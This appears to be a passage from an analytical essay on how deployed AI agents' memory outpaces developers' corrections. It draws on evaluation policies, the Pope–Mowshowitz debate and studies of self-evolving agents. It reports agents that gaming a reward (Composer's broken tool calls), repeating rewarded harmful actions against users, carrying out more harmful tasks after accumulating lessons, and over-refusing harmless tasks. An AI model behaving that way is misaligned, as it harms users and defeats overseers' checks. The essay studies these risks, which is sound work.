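METR then kept the June model and improved its harness, rewriting the prompts and adding tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning. In the most elaborate version, the agent generated eight possible actions at each step, and a separate model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among them. The success rate rose from 30% to 38%, a difference that could be due to chance. Two popular open-source harnesses did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

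METR tentatively concluded that it was hard to greatly improve a model that a competent developer had already trained to act as an agent. It noted that its figures could be too high because it had picked tasks of middling difficulty, which tends to exaggerate differences between agents. They could also be too low, because it tried only some of the known techniques, could not train the weights freely, and used tasks that were mostly not dangerous. Developers may have left more room for improvement in dangerous tasks because they haven't optimised their models for them.

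Later results suggest that 8 points is too small for a general margin. In the 2026 *Self-Harness* experiments, agents that edited their own minimal harnesses gained between 3.5 and 41 points, depending on the model and the tasks. METR tested a harness after it had finished building it, so its experiments also couldn't measure what an agent adds by keeping notes for months.

How well the developer tests the system on the first day affects the margin too. A test with a poor harness leaves easy gains that others may find in the first week. According to Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the European Union's code of practice requires developers to use up-to-date methods to draw out a model's abilities and to match their tests to how they expect people to use it. They can do this by adapting the harness, tools, prompts or amount of computation.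 A developer could meet these requirements on release day and still test an agent with an empty memory, because the notes don't exist yet.

### What starts the next test

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not it has released a new model. Each report covers every model that was publicly available on a date no more than 30 days before the report. Between reports, Anthropic must produce a separate analysis if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of finding that a model in use inside the company poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research.

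The regular reports have a fixed schedule and the extra analyses depend on Anthropic's own models, so a large improvement in a customer's agent triggers neither. The next scheduled report may take the improvement into account, but the slow learner makes 40% of its gain between reports if they are three months apart, and 64% if they are six months apart. The fast learner makes nearly all of its gain in either case.

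Testing more often can also make the tests worse. An earlier version of the policy called for evaluations every three months. According to the policy's version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company reported in October 2024 that its latest round had finished three days late because staff were still improving their methods for drawing out the models' abilities. It lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Some of its tests had also lacked basic techniques such as chain-of-thought prompting.

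The same notes describe a problem with the "6x scaling buffer", the earlier policy's margin for growth in the scale of the models. In one field, Anthropic hadn't designed its tests to establish that buffer and couldn't predict one with confidence using its methods, so it relied on observation and rough predictions. Anyone who uses the formula for $R$ will have the same difficulty, since both $M$ and $G$ are forecasts.

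A scheduled review can find faults that have nothing to do with a new model. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) disclosed an 11-month gap in the company's bioweapon classifiers and downgraded a verdict Anthropic had reached in February, according to Constantin's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The gap lasted nearly twice the longest interval the policy allows between reports, so a regular schedule doesn't guarantee that the next review will catch a fault.

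The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) combines a fixed schedule with a longer list of events. Under its rules for models that could cause large-scale harm, a company that signs must update its safety report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one it has already assessed.

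The company must also update the report earlier if it has good reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Such reasons include further post-training, additional tools, more computation during use, and a material change in how other systems use the model. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. The code also calls for lighter tests at chosen points in a model's life, and for a safety margin that allows for improvements after the assessment.

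Of these rules, the code's list of events comes closest to covering deployment-time gains. Before adding a memory tool to its own product, a developer would probably have to consider whether it needs a new assessment. The bank's notes are harder to cover, because the developer must first learn about them. Samwald and colleagues require companies to monitor models in the systems they provide themselves. For other systems, they suggest collecting user feedback and watching public forums, but a bank's private notes may never show up there.

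The bank probably has no such duty. The code's transparency section, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), discusses organisations that become responsible for a model by fine-tuning or otherwise modifying it, and limits their commitments to that modification. Notes don't change the model's weights, so they would be unlikely to count as a modification.

### A wait before building the next model

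In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive proposes a "speed limit" on AI that improves AI (Amodei, 2026). After a new frontier model finishes training, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. The limit would be part of a law for leading AI companies that would also include risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Amodei opposes a general pause.

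Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself, a 14-day wait that it may lengthen later, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). In the same month as the proposal, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

Amodei's limit addresses the problem of each model helping to build the next one faster than people can check it. The wait could give evaluators time to study a model before it affects its successor. But the limit covers only research on future models' capabilities, so a customer's agent, such as one at a bank, could keep adding to its notes throughout the wait.

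Critics doubt that it would slow even that race much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put the proposal into a published model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Amodei had written in an earlier essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is harsher. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he calls the 14-day wait inadequate and supposes that only six more generations of Claude might separate the start of rapid self-improvement from dangerous levels of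 ability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

Slowing development could even lengthen the response delay for ordinary faults if a developer fixes them only in new models. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also postponed the first large training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security. If a six-week delay extended a 60-day release interval to 102 days, the average wait in the illustration would rise from 60 days to 81, and the slow learner would make 36% of its gain before a correction instead of 28%. The developer can avoid this by continuing to release corrected versions of its existing models in the meantime.

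## Where the developers' delay resembles the genetic one and where it differs

Developers can plan for a deployed agent's memory, block some of its answers without retraining, and aim new training at one particular fault, none of which genes could do to culture. But like culture, an agent's notes outlive the model that wrote them, so a corrected model may pick up its predecessor's habits. Pope thinks the human case provides no evidence of a coming jump in AI capability, while Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks it provides some.

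### Pope's three conditions

Pope treats human evolution as one learning process inside another, with selection as the outer process and the brain as the inner one. On his account, the jump in human capability came when culture began to preserve learning that had previously been lost.

For AI to repeat this jump for the same reasons, Pope argued in 2023, a developer would have to:

- deliberately build an inner learner whose objective ignores human values, as the brain's pleasures and pains ignore how many descendants a person leaves;
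- give it about a billion times as much optimisation as the outer process;
- let it run without supervising, limiting or correcting it.

He compares this to a carmaker that fits landmines as hubcaps. If its cars explode, other carmakers learn almost nothing about the safety of their own. He also thinks such a lopsided system would waste computation. Researchers have built AI systems with one learner inside another. One such method, model-agnostic meta-learning, used 10 to 40 times more computation in its inner loop, but later work got about the same performance after removing almost all of that loop.

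Pope also put his case in terms of probability. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that general features of learning systems cause sudden jumps, in AI as well as in humans, and let $J$ be the fact that humans had one. Bayes' rule gives the odds on $H$ after taking $J$ into account:

$$\frac{P(H \mid J)}{P(\text{not } H \mid J)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(J \mid H)}{P(J \mid \text{not } H)}$$

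Both sides expect a human jump if $H$ is true. On Pope's reading, Soares thinks a jump would have been very unlikely otherwise, which makes it strong evidence for $H$. Pope thinks a jump was almost certain either way, because so much learning was going to waste. In that case the last fraction is about 1 and the odds barely change. Someone who starts out 20% confident in $H$ should become 71% confident if humans had a 10% chance of a jump without $H$, but only 26% confident if they had a 70% chance.

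### Mowshowitz's reply

Mowshowitz objects that knowing the mechanism in one case doesn't make the case uninformative. Any two cases differ in some part of their mechanism, so Pope's standard would rule out most arguments from past examples. If a major carmaker had fitted landmines as hubcaps, that would matter to anyone who relies on companies to avoid obvious dangers. He also imagines a history in which civilisation took millions of years to develop and people consciously tried to leave as many descendants as possible. He argues that such a history would be a reason to worry less about AI, so the real history should make people worry more.

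This reasoning is correct, but the effect may be tiny. Pope replied that the alternative history is close to impossible, so learning that it didn't happen should hardly change anyone's mind. Mowshowitz agreed that a jump that was bound to happen would be no evidence, and that people should then discuss the mechanisms directly. The disagreement therefore depends on how certain the human jump was. Pope's near-certainty seems too strong, given Kulveit's doubts about whether wasted learning was the cause. A small increase, like the one from 20% to 26%, is easier to defend.

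Mowshowitz also thinks Pope's conditions are stricter than they need to be. He argues that an inner learner could be dangerous even if nobody built it on purpose, and that it doesn't have to be a billion times stronger than the outer process, only better at the things that matter. Supervision can also exist but be too weak. Genes restrain culture, since a religious order whose members have no children can grow only by recruiting, but this restraint worked better when culture changed slowly. Pope answered that he had listed the conditions for repeating the human jump, not for every way AI could go wrong. Showing that AI doesn't meet them would therefore remove only one argument for danger.

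### How deployed agents measure up

Pope wrote about training, but his conditions also apply to a deployed agent if the developer's releases count as the outer process and the agent's notes as the inner one.

The billion-fold condition is a poor test. If the bank's agent writes 200 notes a day, it writes 12,000 in the 60 days between two releases. About 100,000 such agents would write 1.2 billion, close to Pope's figure for one brain. But many of those notes would repeat one another, and a release comes from a long training run, while a generation of selection is a single step. Mowshowitz is right that the ratio matters less than whether the inner process outpaces the outer one in the ways that matter. In most experiments with fixed weights so far, gains level off.

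The condition about values is closer to being met, because memory systems usually store whatever helped an agent finish its task. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents built on seven models collect lessons from harmless tasks only, without changing the models' weights, and then gave them harmful tasks. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks than before on each of three tests. On a test of web-browsing agents, the share rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

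The lessons were mostly about how to complete tasks and seldom about when to refrain. Giving the agent more of them at once made it less safe, though each was harmless by itself. To check that longer prompts weren't the cause, Zhao and colleagues replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. With those instructions, GPT-4o carried out 38% of the harmful tasks, compared with 51% in the matching run with lessons.

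Still, these agents had some regard for human values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed or refused to carry out 77% of the harmful tasks even with its lessons, because the model had already learned a lot about what people want. Evolution never gave the brain a comparable understanding of what selection favoured.

Whether anyone intervenes while the agent runs depends on who operates it and what they can see.

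### What developers can do and genes can't

Natural selection can't prepare for an invention that doesn't exist yet, but developers can train a model for the tools and memory they expect it to use. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) describes the model as the company's first trained to work across several context windows, the limited stretches of text a model can read at once, by compacting the history as it goes. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes Memory-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to teach agents when to add, change or delete a note. Developers could also run their safety tests on a model with a full memory.

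But developers foresee only some of the uses. In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a designer who creates humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants them to leave many descendants. She gives them a taste for sugar and a dislike of injury, checks that these drives work well there, and leaves. When she returns today, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives and a drug that suppresses the hunger she designed. The drives are the same, but people have changed their surroundings so much that the drives now lead to behaviour she never expected. Byrnes thinks another 100,000 years would surprise her even more, so he rejects the idea that the human jump was a single event that is now over.

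He attributes this to three abilities working together: coming up with ideas, selecting the good ones and building on them without limit. In January 2025 he thought that publicly available models couldn't do this to any significant degree, because they could accumulate what they worked out only within one context window or through training. Memory systems such as the one in the banking experiment have since weakened that constraint, but nobody has shown that agents with such a memory keep improving without limit. Byrnes's objection is therefore strong for agents that keep finding new things to do, but weaker for an agent that answers the same card queries every week.

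Developers can also change what a model does without retraining it. Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks the relevant safeguards, and only a small number of trusted partners can use it. Emptying an agent's memory is even simpler for its owner, whereas nobody can erase a society's culture so easily. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents without the lessons stayed close to their original level of safety, so deleting the lessons should undo most of the harm, along with whatever the agent had gained.

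None of this helps a developer whose model runs on someone else's machines. Tablan and colleagues chose Mistral Large partly because organisations that must keep control of their data can run it themselves. If the bank ran the model itself, the developer couldn't block an answer or read a note. The developer would have even less influence than genes have over culture, since every child at least carries the latest genes.

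Another advantage is that developers can see a particular behaviour and train against it, whereas selection can't remove one bad habit without affecting the rest of a person's behaviour. Pope argues that training also gives much finer control than selection, even to a developer who has no idea how the model works inside. Gradient descent calculates a correction for each weight, while selection only keeps whole variants that do better.

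That argument applies to the weights but not to the notes an agent writes. The agent tries something, sees how it turned out and writes a rule, without calculating how each word of the rule affected the result, so the process is closer to selection. One advantage of notes is that people can read them.

Developers can also choose a target and get behaviour they didn't intend, as Cursor found when Composer learned to make broken tool calls to avoid a penalty. An agent's notes can cause the same problem. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) wrote 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a record of earlier actions and the feedback on them. In more than 60% of cases, leading models repeated what had earned good feedback before, against the interests of the user or the company. They never did this without the records. One medical agent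 responded to a user who had been shot with only reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply. The paper illustrates the problem with a service agent that learns to offer refunds nobody has asked for, much like the invented fault in the bank's agent. Because the researchers wrote the records by hand, the 60% figure is evidence that such memories can mislead a good model, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in real use.

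Finally, developers can use AI to speed up their own work, including searching conversations for faults, writing training examples and running tests. Culture didn't speed up genetic selection in this way, since inventing writing didn't make selection any faster. But AI can speed up the agent's growth in capability just as much as the developers' work. The table shows what happens to the slow learner from the earlier model if AI halves the wait for corrections, the agent's time constant or both.

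| What AI speeds up | Wait | Time constant | Gain made before the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 days | 180 days | 28% |
| Only the corrections | 30 days | 180 days | 15% |
| Only the agent's learning | 60 days | 90 days | 49% |
| Both | 30 days | 90 days | 28% |

Pope doesn't expect faster research to break alignment by itself. He listed eight alignment methods and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicted that none of the 88 pairs would clash badly, though he said researchers should measure this. Mowshowitz answered that the methods had only been used on systems of roughly current ability. Byrnes thinks an AI able to make alignment research ten times faster would already be the kind of autonomous system that the research was supposed to make safe. AI-accelerated research is the least reassuring of the differences from genes, because it helps only if developers use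 AI more for corrections than for new abilities.

### What a new model inherits

Children learn the culture around them whatever genes they carry. Similarly, a new model can start work with the notes of the model it replaced, and those notes may be very useful. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that a collection of skills built up by a mid-sized model, used unchanged, raised the score of Claude Opus 5 by 15.6 points on a retail customer-service test. It added only one point on an airline test, where Opus already scored close to 90%. *Memory Transfer Learning* found that coding agents benefited from the notes of both stronger and weaker models, though each model did best with its own.

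Inherited notes can also lose value. In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) had one small model turn a long history into a memory and another answer questions from it. They made up 48 histories and used random codes as answers, so that neither model could know them from training. They compared the second model's accuracy with its accuracy on a memory it had written itself. With ordinary written notes, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when one model read the other's notes and 13.3 points lower when the roles were reversed. With facts stored in a fixed format, such as "project A, deadline, Friday", it made almost no difference which model had written the memory.

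The notes did worse than they could have mainly because their writer had left facts out. Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes by rewriting them, and counted a repair as successful if it restored 90% of the accuracy the new model had with its own notes. Without the original history, the repair failed in all 48 cases. With it, the repair succeeded in 34 of 48 cases in one direction. The models were small and the histories artificial, but keeping the original records is still sound advice, because the notes alone may not contain enough to correct them.

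Inherited notes can also prolong the response delay. Suppose the bank's agent has noted that customers are happier when it offers a refund. The developer trains the next model not to offer refunds that the bank forbids, and the bank installs it on the first day. The new model then searches the old notes, finds the advice to offer refunds, and may follow it despite its corrected weights. These studies of inherited memory measured skill and recall, so they don't show how often a new model would pick up a bad habit from old notes. An owner could check by running the developer's safety tests twice, once with an empty memory and once with the inherited one.

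### Changes between updates

Agents can also become less safe well before the next update. In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues let agents keep learning from harmless tasks and tested their safety every 20 steps. The share of harmful tasks the agents carried out rose sharply near the start and stayed high, and no model returned to its original level. In runs of more than 800 steps, safety kept declining. A busy customer-service agent could handle 20 cases in a morning, so the sharpest change might come months before the developer's next model.

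Developers, like selection, often act only after results appear. OpenAI investigated the goblins after users had complained about the model's manner. Waiting does more harm with a changing memory than with a fixed set of documents. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* points out that an error in looking up a fixed document stays within that lookup, while an error in a memory that the agent keeps rewriting can persist and build up. The paper proposes separating the process that changes the memory from the one that controls which changes to allow. An owner could then stop a bad lesson before it affected any customers, which selection could never do. Agents resemble culture in this respect only because of how companies run them today, which companies could change.

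### AIs that refine their own training data

Pope saw two ways AI progress might still become very fast. AI systems could help with AI research, or they could gather and improve the data that they or their successors train on. He considered the second route riskier, because feedback loops in the data could lead a system away from values people can accept. A model gets more of its values from its data than from its design. He also granted that this route is closer to human culture, since each round's output becomes training data for the next.

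Pope still thought the risk was manageable, because training a model to do something in one situation mainly makes it do similar things in similar situations, and because AI has no huge store of wasted learning that could be released. He also expected the loop to stall in most fields. A model can improve on its own output only with some test that tells good output from bad, and most such tests eventually start to reward the wrong things. Chess and formal proofs are exceptions, because their rules settle whether a player has won or a proof is correct. Mowshowitz was not reassured. He argued that parents and schools also prepare material to teach the next generation, so this route works by the same mechanism Pope had used to explain the human jump.

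Shao and colleagues found that all the models they tested were less safe after training with Absolute-Zero, a method in which a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. They also trained two models with 7 billion weights this way for 200 steps, testing them every ten steps, and found that safety declined gradually. A computer-using agent that planned its own training lost the ability to refuse harmful instructions and no longer avoided fake websites designed to steal passwords.

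These results support Pope's worry more than his reassurance. Practising coding problems changed how the models responded to harmful requests, though the two have little in common. However, the models were fairly small, and a developer could add safety examples to every round and stop when test results got worse.

A developer could also train its next model on the notes of deployed agents, so that retraining absorbs what the agents have learned since release. Biology has no real equivalent, because what people learn doesn't get written into their children's genes. Training on the notes would help developers keep up, but any bad lesson they missed would then be in the weights of every copy of the new model.

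### If retraining were instant

If a developer could train, test and ship a new model instantly, the bank's invented delay of 149 days would fall only to 77, because people would still need time to diagnose the fault, write training examples and switch models. An agent with a time constant of 180 days would make 35% of its gain before the correction, down from 56%. Much of the argument from timing would therefore still hold, unless people also noticed faults and switched models faster.

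Other differences and resemblances do depend on how quickly developers can retrain a model. If retraining were instant, nothing could accumulate between updates, it wouldn't matter whether AI helped the developer more than the agent, and a quick filter would lose its main advantage over new training.

Even if developers retrained models faster, inherited notes and downloaded copies would remain a problem, because new weights don't delete old notes or replace files on private machines. A model could still learn to game a badly chosen reward, and would do so sooner. Someone would also still have to decide what the developer should train for, including how many wrongly refused customers to accept for each harm prevented. When Zhao and colleagues let agents store lessons about refusing harmful tasks, the agents became safer but also began to refuse harmless tasks.

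Byrnes describes a more general problem that no increase in speed would remove. A plan based on a false belief tends to fail, in banking as much as in physics, and the failure helps correct the belief, but nothing corrects a bad aim in the same way. An agent that starts working in a new field therefore gets constant feedback on its skill, but gets feedback on its values only when a person notices and objects. Soares's prediction rests on this asymmetry.

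Byrnes also sets out the optimists' answer, which doesn't depend on speed either. People usually find it easier to say what they want than to work out how to get it. Someone who doesn't know how to make a deadly virus can still be firmly against making one, and a model can learn that preference long before it could make one. Slow retraining matters much less if such preferences hold as an agent's abilities and ideas change. Otherwise, fast retraining helps only with failures that people notice in time.
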